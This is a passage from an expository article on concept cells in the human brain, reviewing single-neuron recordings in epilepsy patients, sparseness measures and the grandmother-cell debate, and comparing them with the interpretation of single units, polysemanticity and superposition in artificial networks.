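# Concept Cells in the Human Brain and the Interpretation of Single Units in Artificial Networks

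## What it means to say that a neuron stands for something

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, place or object, and respond similarly to a photograph of it, a drawing of it or its written name. Neuroscientists have found them in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex. Researchers disagree about whether a single cell can stand for a person, place or object by itself, or whether it is one member of a large group of cells that do so together. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, because some of their units also respond to one recognisable thing.

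The best-known case comes from patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, described a cell in one patient's hippocampus that fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all to the other pictures in a set of 87. Someone who hears of this result might conclude any of the following:

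- The cell responds to Jennifer Aniston.
- The cell responds only to Jennifer Aniston.
- The brain represents Jennifer Aniston in that cell.
- The brain needs that cell to recognise her.

These are different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

The claim that the cell responds to Jennifer Aniston is closest to the observation, but it already goes beyond the seven photographs. Because it is about a person, it predicts how the cell would respond to pictures the patient never saw. It also needs a qualification, since the cell did not respond in the same session when Aniston appeared beside the actor Brad Pitt.

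A half-hour session cannot show that a cell responds *only* to one person, because that is a claim about everything the patient could recognise. Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to make that claim. Some of the other units they recorded responded to two different individuals. They also argued that if a cell responded to just one of the thousands of things a person knows, an experimenter with about ninety pictures would be very lucky to include it, so the cells they found probably also respond to things the patients were not shown.

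Saying that the neuron represents Aniston implies that something reads its signal, and the recording does not show this. An experimenter can tell from the cell's firing whether Aniston is on the screen, but it does not follow that other parts of the patient's brain read the cell in that way, or that they could not get the same information from many other cells.

As for whether a neuron is needed, Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective neurons may exist but doubt that they contribute to recognition. They imagine a food-serving machine run by a neural network. The network takes in a customer's weight, cholesterol, heart rate and so on, and its outputs drive four devices that fetch pie, salad, noodles or steak. Another output, trained in the same way, connects only to a small lamp, which turns red for pie and green for salad. Recordings from that output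 would be perfectly informative, but cutting it would not change what any customer was served.

They support the analogy with recordings from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, made while monkeys distinguished trees from other things. A classifier using the neurons' responses picked the right category 83% of the time. It did about as well without the 57 neurons that responded to only one category, and much worse without 49 more broadly tuned ones. But the neurons were left out only of the analysis and were still active in the monkeys' brains. The result therefore shows that the information was available elsewhere in the recorded sample, but not where the monkeys got it.

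### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

A *unit* is one element whose activity a researcher measures. In brain recordings, a single unit is the spikes (electrical pulses) that the researcher assigns to one cell, and a multi-unit is the spikes assigned to a few cells that the electrode cannot separate. *Selectivity* is how few of the things tested a unit responds to, and *invariance* is how similarly it responds to different presentations of the same thing. A unit that fired to one photograph of Aniston but not to the other six would be selective without being invariant. A unit that fired to every picture shown would be invariant only because it responded to everything, so it would not be selective. Concept cells are interesting because they are both selective and invariant.

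Both terms describe a single unit, while a *code* describes how a whole set of units jointly represents concepts. The table below shows how six imaginary units respond to four concepts. Each string of digits lists units 1 to 6 in order, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one.

| Concept shown | Localist code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Aniston | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
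| Halle Berry | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Sydney Opera House | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Tower of Pisa | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |

In a *localist* code, the activity of a single unit is enough to show that a particular thing is present. If unit 1 is active, Aniston is present, regardless of what the other units are doing. More than one unit can stand for the same thing, as two do for Aniston here.

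In a *distributed* code, only the pattern across units identifies the stimulus. Unit 1 in the right-hand column is active for both Aniston and Berry, so unit 2 is needed to tell them apart. Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, calls a code fully distributed when the whole set of neurons is needed to carry the information. For neurons that are either on or off, the extreme case has half of them active for any one stimulus, as in this column.

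In a *sparse* code, a small fraction of units is active for any one thing (the third used here is a crude stand-in for the much smaller fractions that matter in practice). A sparse code cannot always be read unit by unit. The localist column can be, but the sparse column is also distributed, since unit 1 is active for both Aniston and the Tower of Pisa, even though the two columns are equally sparse. Aniston's row is the same in both, so an experimenter who showed only pictures of her could not tell which code was in use. The codes differ in how units 1 and 2 respond to other things.

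Rolls argues that a localist code needs a new neuron for every new object and hides similarities, since two similar objects share no active unit. Simple counting supports his point about capacity. Six units can represent six concepts if each concept has its own unit, but 15 if each concept activates two units and 20 if each activates three. He adds that losing one neuron may mean losing the concept, but this applies only if a single neuron represents the concept.

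However, shared units can make different combinations indistinguishable when several things are present at once. If the patterns simply add, Aniston together with the Opera House switches on units 1 to 4 in the sparse column, and so does Berry together with the Tower of Pisa. This never happens in the localist column.

### Two kinds of sparseness

Unit 1 responds to two of the four concepts in both the sparse and the distributed columns. The columns differ in how many units are active at a time, so a researcher needs two measurements. *Lifetime sparseness* is how small a share of the stimuli one unit responds to, and *population sparseness* is how small a share of the units responds to one stimulus.

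The usual measure for both bears the names of Edmund Rolls and Alessandro Treves. For one unit tested with S stimuli, where r is its firing rate to each stimulus, it is

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

with both means taken over the S stimuli. If a unit fires at one fixed rate to some fraction of the stimuli and is silent to the rest, *a* is exactly that fraction. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 1. For population sparseness the formula is the same, and the means run over the units' responses to a single stimulus. The scale can mislead, because a *low* value of *a* means a sparse response.

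Here is a small matrix of firing rates, in spikes per second, on which the two come apart.

| | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C | Picture D | Lifetime *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Unit 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unit 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unit 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unit 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unit 6 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Population *a* | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | |

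Unit 2 has a mean rate of 5, whose square is 25, and a mean squared rate of 100, which gives 0.25, the most selective value possible with four pictures. Yet the response to picture A is as dense as possible, because every unit fires. The response to picture B is very sparse, because only one unit fires, but that unit fires to every picture. So finding a highly selective cell does not show that the population around it uses a sparse code, and a sparse population response does not show that the active cells are selective.

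None of this shows in the averages. The lifetime column and the population row both have a mean of 0.375, because with on-off responses each mean is the fraction of the table's cells that are filled. With graded firing rates, the two averages can differ. Rolls reports that they are close in several areas of the monkey brain, and he takes this as a sign that different neurons' responses are largely uncorrelated.

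His figures also show how much the value depends on the analyst's choices. Inferior temporal neurons tested with 68 stimuli, 23 of them faces, had an average lifetime value of 0.65. A neuron that responded to only one stimulus would have scored 1/68, or about 0.015. After he subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing, the average fell to 0.33. That average still excludes the neurons that responded to none of the 68 stimuli, which were at least ten times as numerous as those included. A different set of stimuli would also have changed the numbers.

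### From the pontifical cell to the cardinal cells

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing predates any recording that could test it. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces it to the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches and on which all the other cells act. James raised this as a possibility but thought the physiology counted against it, since no cell in the brain seemed to be pre-eminent enough. Half a century later the physiologist Charles Sherrington considered the same cell and rejected it in favour of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". Both were asking where experience as a whole comes together, which is a larger question than where the brain represents a single face.

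The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski gave the first detailed answer to the narrower question in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the cat's visual system respond to more and more specific patterns, such as an edge at a particular angle. Konorski supposed that this progression continued up to single cells for faces, hands, places or emotional expressions. He called them gnostic units and proposed that they lie together in "gnostic fields", partly because damage to particular regions of cortex can destroy the ability to recognize particular kinds of thing. Soon afterwards, Gross and his colleagues reported cells in monkeys that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Most face cells, though, fire at least weakly to a variety of faces, so they are less selective than Konorski's theory predicts.

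The term *grandmother cell* comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told his students in a course at MIT around 1969. An imaginary neurosurgeon locates some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy can still recall the red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. In the story, the cells respond selectively to mothers and are also necessary for Portnoy's concept of his own mother. Lettvin gave that concept thousands of cells, so the single-cell version that critics find easy to dismiss is not his.

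A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one familiar thing and nothing else, though definitions vary. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that the phrase was vague from early on, since writers used it both for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother and for a cell that responds to any grandmother. They also left open whether her voice or the smell of her cooking should activate the cell. Barwich warns against treating the term as another name for Konorski's gnostic units, because more than one mechanism can produce a localised response to a complex object.

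In 1972 Horace Barlow, a physiologist of vision, took a position between James's pope and Sherrington's democracy. He thought that a small number of cells, but not a single one, could capture everything in a percept. He called these *cardinal* cells because there are more cardinals than popes. One of the five "dogmas" in his paper, reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolises. Each cell therefore has a meaning of its own, as a word does, and representing a scene takes several cells, as a sentence takes several words. The code is localist for the parts of the scene and combinatorial for the whole, which makes Barlow hard to classify. Rolls counts him among those who speculated that one or a few grandmother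 cells represent an object, while Gross presents him as a critic of the idea.

### Units in artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers output by units in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activity. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task, and ordinarily nobody assigns a meaning to any unit in the middle layers. If one of these units responds to Jennifer Aniston, researchers have to discover that, as they did with neurons in the hippocampus.

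Researchers can study an artificial network far more thoroughly than the brain of a hospital patient. They can measure every unit, show the network a million pictures instead of 87, and switch units off. This makes it easier to test whether a unit responds to only one thing and whether the network needs that unit, although even a million pictures are a sample of the network's possible inputs.

Many researchers hope, for practical reasons, that single units will be readable. A network does too much arithmetic for anyone to follow number by number. If each unit had one meaning, a person could list what the network takes into account, trace a wrong answer to the units behind it, look for properties of the input that should play no part in a decision, and alter one unit without affecting other concepts. In a distributed code, an analyst would first have to work out which combinations of units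 represent which concepts, and adjusting one unit would affect every concept that shares it.

The hope can fail because a unit may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as violins and bridges. Its activity alone then does not show which of them is present. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, either with one unit or with a direction, which is a particular mixture of activity across many units. One explanation of polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are present at a time, because the overlaps then seldom cause the kind of confusion that the Opera House and the Tower of Pisa produced above. Listing the units of such a network does not list its features, and a unit that looks like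 a violin detector in a test without bridges may be a small part of something else.

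## Neurons that respond to one person or place in epilepsy patients

Researchers can record single cells in a living person's hippocampus only in patients whose doctors have a medical reason to put electrodes there. Nearly all the evidence on concept cells comes from such patients, and the conclusions it can support depend on how researchers collect it.

### From the electrode to the unit

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp electrodes don't locate it, they implant electrodes inside the brain and wait for seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. For deep targets such as the hippocampus, the surgeon inserts a thin flexible probe whose metal contacts pick up the summed activity of many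 cells. The doctors alone decide where the probes go. For research, a bundle of microwires, each 40 micrometres wide, runs through the probe's hollow core and extends 3 to 5 mm beyond its tip. Researchers run their experiments while patients are on the ward, awake and able to talk, for a few days to a couple of weeks.

A microwire picks up spikes from every cell close enough to its tip. Researchers separate the cells by *spike sorting*, in which software filters the signal, marks each point where the voltage crosses a threshold, and groups the resulting spikes by shape, since one cell's spikes look much alike from a fixed wire. A neuron cannot fire again for a few milliseconds after a spike (its refractory period), so if many spikes in a group follow one another within 3 ms, the group must contain more than one cell. A group that appears to come from one cell counts as a single unit, and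 a group of several cells that the software cannot split further counts as a multi-unit. A multi-unit that responds to two people may contain one cell that responds to both, or two cells that respond to one person each.

Rey and colleagues show how much the detection of concept cells depends on spike sorting. In 16 minutes of recording from one wire in the hippocampus, they detected 17,439 spikes and sorted them into five groups. One group, with 4% of the spikes, fired strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and another, with 1%, fired to the Taj Mahal. In the unsorted signal, the Putin response was hard to see and the Taj Mahal response was invisible. Concept cells are often nearly silent until the right picture appears, so they are the first cells that careless sorting misses.

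The other difficulty is finding a picture that a recorded neuron responds to. Researchers start with a screening session of about half an hour, in which the patient sees roughly 100 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, in mixed order. They choose celebrities and landmarks the patient knows, and often photographs of relatives and friends, because earlier work found that these neurons are more likely to respond to personally relevant pictures.

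### The 2005 study and its test of invariance

In a 2005 study, Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed eight patients about 94 pictures in a screening session and identified those that made at least one unit respond. Within hours, they ran a testing session with three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. If too few pictures had produced responses, they used the ones with the strongest responses. An average testing session had 89 pictures, with several views each of 14 people or things and single views of others. Patients pressed a key to indicate whether each picture contained a human face, which kept them looking at the pictures. All the main results come from the 21 testing sessions, so a chance burst of spikes during screening could affect which people or things were tested but could not count as evidence.

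For each picture, the researchers counted spikes between 300 and 1,000 ms after it appeared and took the median over six showings. They called this a response if it exceeded the unit's average baseline by five standard deviations and was at least two spikes. The Jennifer Aniston cell averaged 0.02 spikes in the baseline period, which put the five-standard-deviation threshold at 0.82 spikes, so the two-spike minimum was the stricter condition. For a more active unit with a baseline of 2.64 spikes, the five-standard-deviation threshold was stricter.

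They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single units and 650 multi-units. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average a responsive unit responded to 2.8% of the pictures. That is two or three pictures out of 89, fewer than the number of views of most of the people shown, so many units must have responded to some views of a person and not to others. To find the units that responded to a person and not just to a particular photograph, the researchers used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a standard way of measuring how well a signal separates two groups. For the Aniston cell it went as follows:

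1. Take the cell's response to each of the 87 pictures, seven of which showed Aniston alone.
2. Set a threshold above the strongest response and lower it gradually. At each level, note the share of Aniston pictures above the threshold (the hit rate) and the share of the other 80 pictures above it (the false positive rate).
3. Plot the hit rate against the false positive rate and measure the area under the curve. If every Aniston picture drew a stronger response than every other picture, the area is 1. If the cell's responses have nothing to do with Aniston, it is about 0.5.
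4. Choose seven pictures at random, measure the area for them in the same way, and repeat this 99 times. The cell passes if the area for Aniston is larger than all 99.

The Aniston cell had an ROC area of 1.00. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed the test, 30 of them single units. The preferred item was a person for 38 of the 51, a landmark for six, an animal for five and a food for two. Their ROC areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. If responses were unrelated to identity, about one unit in a hundred would pass by chance. The real rate was probably a little higher, because the researchers tested each unit only on people it had already responded to, and one strong response raises the score for that person. Even so, 51 is far more than chance would explain.

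A high area under the ROC curve does not prove that a cell responds to only one person. Suppose a cell fired equally to the seven pictures of Aniston and to seven pictures of someone else, and to nothing else in the set. Each Aniston picture would produce a stronger response than 73 of the other 80 pictures and tie with seven. Counting a tie as half, the area is 76.5/80, or 0.96, which is above the median of the units that passed. The test shows that a unit's responses group by identity. The evidence for selectivity is the small share of pictures that produced any response, though eight of the 51 units responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object.

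In the same study, a hippocampal cell in another patient fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman, and the letters of her name, but not to other women in the Catwoman costume. The stimuli that made it fire share no simple visual property. A multi-unit in another recording fired to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. The buildings' resemblance, which presumably misled the patient, could explain the responses to the photographs, but the multi-unit also fired to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower".

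Responses to names were uncommon. The researchers showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both an individual and that individual's name, but to no other name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming that each cell codes for one percept. Some units had two preferences, finding a cell's picture so quickly would have taken luck if it responded to only one, and half an hour was enough to try only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. They did claim that the code is sparse and *explicit*, meaning that an observer could in principle tell who is on the screen from a very small number of neurons.

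### Names, voices and smells

A few cells respond to a person's written name as well as to pictures of them, which shared visual features cannot explain. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009) also tested spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, they recorded over 750 neurons in seven patients, using three pictures of each person or object and its written and spoken name. A hippocampal neuron fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, which defends the view that single cells carry readable meanings, also cites a neuron in the entorhinal cortex that fired to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and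 spoken name. A computer pronounced the names, so the neurons cannot have been responding to the person's own voice. The 2009 study also found that responses across the senses become more common along the pathway through the medial temporal lobe, and that such a response can develop within a day or two of a patient first encountering a person or thing.

Showing each picture six times is enough to find a strong response but not to compare one response with another, so Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed every stimulus 30 times. They recorded 450 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients, and 35 responded to at least one stimulus. Seven of the 35 responded to more than one person, so there were 47 pairs of a unit and a person it responded to. In 36 of the 47 (77%), the unit responded to the different pictures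 of the person as a group. In 28%, it also responded to both the written and the spoken name, more often in the hippocampus than in the amygdala.

A decoder, a program that guesses the stimulus from the spikes, could identify which picture of a person the patient was looking at better than chance for only seven of the 35 units. When a unit responded to both a picture and a written name, those responses differed more often than responses to two pictures did. Response strength differed significantly in 20% of picture pairs and 35% of picture-name pairs, and latency (the delay before the response) differed in 8% and 44%. These neurons carry little information about which photograph is on the screen and somewhat more about whether the patient is seeing a picture or reading a name.

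Using an earlier set of recordings, Rey and colleagues compared pairs of pictures of different people or things that both drew responses from the same unit. The two responses differed in strength in 14% of the pairs, about as rarely as for two pictures of the same person, although they differed in latency more often. A unit that responds to two people therefore tends to fire about equally to both, so its spike count would show that one of them was present but not which one. A localist reading of such a unit fails even though the unit responds to very few things, and similarly to different photographs of the same one.

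Smells, as well as images and sounds, can activate these neurons. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the picture, smell and written name of a banana. Another neuron, in an early olfactory area, responded to liquorice in the same three forms and also to the smell of anise, which often flavours liquorice sweets.

### What the patient has learned and what the patient has in mind

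*Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015) showed that what a neuron responds to can change in minutes. The results described so far all fit a fixed label, such as a cell that responds to Halle Berry however she is presented. After a screening session, the researchers paired pictures of a person or animal with pictures of a landmark, choosing pairs in which a neuron fired to one picture and not the other. They made composite images with the person or animal in front of the landmark, and tested whether patients had learned the pairings. One patient's hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes per second to a photograph of a relative and at 3.6 to the Eiffel Tower, no more than its baseline. After the patient saw the relative at the tower once and learned the pairing, the neuron fired at 7.6 spikes per second to the tower alone.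 Its average response to the other landmarks went down.

Ison and colleagues recorded 613 units in 14 patients, and 51 of these units responded to a picture before learning. Of those 51, 21 came to fire selectively to the paired picture, when two or three would be expected by chance. Fourteen of the 21 had first responded to a person and seven to a landmark. Of the 562 units that had not responded to any picture beforehand, 12 began responding to one, fewer than expected by chance. So the new associations appeared in cells that already responded to one picture in the pair.

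The neuron may have begun to respond to the tower as well as the relative, or it may still respond only to the relative, whom the patient thinks of when looking at the tower. Timing can help distinguish these explanations, since being reminded of someone takes longer than seeing them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) point out in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that in about half of the cases, the response to the newly paired picture came as quickly as the response to the original one. They take this to mean that the cell's own tuning had changed. In the other half, thinking of the relative remains a good explanation.

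A comparison task gives clear cases of the second kind. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts*, asked 12 patients questions such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", then showed them two pictures one after the other and had them choose the one that answered the question. Each session used only four pictures. Of 2,512 recorded neurons, 61 qualified as concept cells, which here meant that they responded to one of the four pictures and also responded more strongly to questions that named the thing in it. One of these cells responded to a tie. When the tie came first and a strawberry second, the cell fired again while the strawberry was on the screen. It did not do so when the patient only had to count red crosses during the same sequence of pictures, or had to compare the strawberry with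 a third thing named in the question.

Thirty-three of the 61 cells behaved like this. The extra firing came about 400 ms later than the response to the preferred picture. The effect depended on meaning, since it did not differ significantly from zero when patients judged which picture was brighter. About a quarter of the concept cells fired to both pictures in a pair when the preferred thing appeared only in the question. An experimenter who did not know what the patient was doing would have recorded the strawberry as a second thing the tie cell responded to. The cell's firing depends on what the patient is thinking about as well as on what the patient sees.

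Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, found something similar in reading. Hippocampal cells that were selective for a particular noun fired again when the patient reached a pronoun that referred to that noun. Because "she" refers to different people in different sentences, a cell that responds to it in this way must be tracking the meaning of the text. This goes beyond the responses to written names in the 2005 study, because patients could know whom a name referred to before the experiment, but could tell whom "she" referred to only from the preceding words.

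### Recall and sleep

Concept cells also fire when no relevant stimulus is present. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 17 patients before, during and after a night's sleep. They built a simple illustrated story of six to 12 slides from up to 12 pictures that had made neurons respond. Patients learned the story in the evening, recalled its contents in order six times, and recalled them again in the morning. The researchers followed 1,415 units through the night, of which 339 responded to at least one picture and 314 to exactly one. They use the term concept cell only for the 86 of those 314 that also responded to the written name of the thing in the picture.

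In the amygdala, 40 of 93 selective units responded to the name, compared with 31 of 98 in the hippocampus and 15 of 123 in the parahippocampal cortex. During recall, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala raised their firing in the five seconds before the picture appeared as feedback, when patients could only be remembering it, but parahippocampal cells did not. If picture selectivity were the only criterion, the parahippocampal units would look like the best examples in the sample because they are the most numerous.

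During slow-wave sleep, the deep stage that researchers associate with strengthening memories, pairs of hippocampal concept cells from the story tended to fire together. The correlation between their spike counts was small, at 0.039, compared with 0.018 for comparable neurons that had responded to no picture. During ripples, brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity in the hippocampus, these correlations rose to 0.182 and 0.040. The pairs did not consistently fire in the order of the story. Of 28 hippocampal pairs with a clear firing order during slow-wave sleep, 11 fired in the story's order and 17 in reverse, no different from chance. In rats and mice, by contrast, neurons that fire at particular places along a path repeat the order of the path during sleep.

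Whether the evening's learning caused the cells to fire together is less certain. Niediek and colleagues had too few pairs of concept cells to test this, so they used selective units in general. Pairs that fired together during recall also did so during learning and later in sleep. The correlation between recall and sleep was significant at 0.202. The correlation between recall and the period before the experiment was slightly larger, at 0.220, but not significant, largely because there were only about half as many pairs to compare. Some of the cells may therefore have fired together all along. The results support the idea that the contents of a recent story become active together during sleep, but they give only weak evidence that hearing the story linked them.

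### Memory rather than recognition

Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested in 2005 that concept cells serve memory. They noted that late visual areas send connections to the medial temporal lobe, and that the hippocampal system has to represent anything a person sees and will later consciously remember. They also acknowledged that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures. The timing of the responses fits a role in memory too. In the 2005 study, responses started around 300 ms after the picture appeared. In a larger sample of 3,278 neurons from 35 patients, Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues found 398 selective units, with average latencies much longer than those in monkeys, so the patient has probably already recognised the picture by the time such a cell fires.

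In the current version of the theory, Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe concept cells as the building blocks of episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own life. They propose that a group of cells in the hippocampus represents a person without any detail of how the person looks, and points to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which stores that detail. They also propose that when someone links two things through experience, the groups of cells representing them begin to overlap, so some cells fire to both. They contrast this with general knowledge, which they think the neocortex organises in hierarchies, where an apple is a fruit and a fruit is a food.

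The account explains why a neuron's second response often looks arbitrary. One neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast, as it would have if it represented the cast as a category. Another responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* For long-standing associations, Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a 2016 study by De Falco and colleagues, in which neurons responded to several things that the patient's experience had connected, sometimes across categories. Neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things.

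Such examples are limited as evidence because almost any two famous people have some connection, and the researcher looks for it after seeing the cell fire. Similarly, Arruda and Quian Quiroga acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the aeroplane neuron reflects a memory of watching the film or only the knowledge that Nielsen was in it. The learning experiment by Ison and colleagues is much better evidence because the researchers chose the pairs in advance and could compare the paired picture with others that the patient had seen just as often.

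Researchers disagree about what concept cells represent. One group reported hippocampal neurons that seemed to represent a whole episode, such as a particular imagined scene, and fired when the patient later remembered it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that patients imagined and remembered each scene only once, and they cite a later study with more trials that found no such neurons. If they are right, a cell for your friend fires in the same way whether you remember meeting her in a café or at work, and the memory of the meeting lies in which cells fire together. Another group has argued that some concept cells respond to visual features that faces share rather than to identities, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga also dispute.

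The recordings show that these cells fire when people recall, compare and read about the things in question, that some of them fire together during slow-wave sleep, and that their responses change as people learn. None of the recordings shows that memory needs these cells. A signal can track something without being needed for it, as the lamp in Thomas and French's food-serving machine would follow the customer's order. Late firing is a good reason to doubt that concept cells are responsible for recognising a picture, but it does not establish what else they do.

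### What the screening and the patients can bias

The studies above count different things, and their totals cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Patients | Units recorded | Units counted | What a counted unit had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 2005 | 8 | 993 | 51 | Pass the ROC test for pictures of one person or thing |
| Ison and colleagues, 2015 | 14 | 613 | 21 | Begin to fire to a newly paired picture |
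| Rey and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 450 | 35 | Respond to any picture or name |
| Bausch and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 2,512 | 61 | Prefer one of four pictures, and questions that name it |
| Niediek and colleagues, 2026 | 17 | 1,415 | 86 | Respond to one picture only, and to its written name |

Each of the 86 cells in the last row responded to exactly one picture because the researchers had removed units that responded to more. That was sensible for a study of sleep, but the result is not evidence that concept cells respond to only one thing. The evidence from the 2021 tie cell is also limited, because the cell was selective among four pictures, a much easier standard than 87.

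Screening also biases the sample more generally, because researchers follow up the pictures that worked. Testing sessions therefore consist largely of things to which at least one recorded neuron responds, and the share of responsive units is probably higher than it would be for a random collection of familiar things. This does not mean that the selectivity is an artefact. In the 2005 study, responsive units responded to 3.1% of the pictures at screening and 2.8% at testing, a difference that was not significant. But Niediek and colleagues note that a unit that responds to nothing in the set may be a concept cell for something that was not shown.

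The choice of pictures also limits which concepts researchers can find. If they show mostly celebrities, landmarks and relatives, they will find cells that respond to those, but they will not learn whether other neurons respond to abstract concepts such as debts or promises. A response threshold of five standard deviations favours quiet cells that fire in sudden bursts. It also excludes weak responses to other pictures, so a cell that fires strongly to one person and faintly to 20 others is counted as selective.

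All of the patients have epilepsy that drugs do not control, and some of the electrodes sit in or near the tissue that causes the seizures. Rey and colleagues say that only a few of the implanted sites usually turn out to be involved, which reduces but does not remove the concern that epilepsy affects the recordings. Electrode placement is a bigger problem for learning where the brain represents a person. Surgeons put electrodes in the medial temporal lobe because seizures often start there, and researchers have few single-cell recordings from parts of the neocortex that matter for general knowledge, such as the front of the temporal lobe. Concept cells are therefore known to exist in the medial temporal lobe, but how common they are elsewhere is mostly unknown. The liquorice neuron from the olfactory area is one hint that they also exist outside the medial temporal lobe.

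## Estimating how many neurons respond to one concept

Recordings from a few dozen units and about 100 pictures cover a tiny part of the medial temporal lobe and a tiny part of what a patient knows. To describe the whole code, researchers estimate the chance that a randomly chosen neuron responds to a randomly chosen picture, which they call sparseness or sparsity. If each response is counted as yes or no, lifetime and population sparseness have the same average. Researchers can multiply this average by the number of neurons in the region to estimate how many respond to one thing, or by the number of things a person knows to estimate how many of them one neuron responds to.

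### A simple product and a high hit rate

In the 2005 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, 132 of 993 units (13.3%) responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.37%, so about one unit in 270 responds to any given picture.

Most of the errors in this figure make it too high. The testing sessions repeated people and things that had already made some unit respond, so the Jennifer Aniston cell counts as responding to seven of 87 pictures, or 8%, although it responded to only one of the people shown. A multi-unit responds whenever any of its cells does. Neurons that never fired a detectable spike are missing from the 993. The strict response threshold, however, lowers the figure because it excludes weak responses.

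A different calculation starts from the hit rate, the share of recorded units that respond to at least one of the pictures shown. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 things, each neuron responds to exactly one of them, and each thing has the same number of neurons. With 94 pictures, the average for a screening session in 2005, 94 in 10,000 neurons should respond, or 0.94%. That is about nine of the 993 units recorded, but 132 responded. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe raises this as a problem for the idea that the recordings have revealed grandmother cells, writing that the hit rate "seems too high".

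Each neuron may respond to more than one thing, which could explain the excess. If it responds to *m* things chosen at random from the 10,000, the chance that none of them is in the 94 pictures is about (1 − 0.0094)^m, which falls to the observed 87% when *m* is about 15. Or each neuron may respond to only one thing, but the neurons together cover only about 700 things instead of 10,000. Or the things in the pictures may have far more neurons than other things do. The 94 things would then have 13% of the neurons, about 14 times an equal share.

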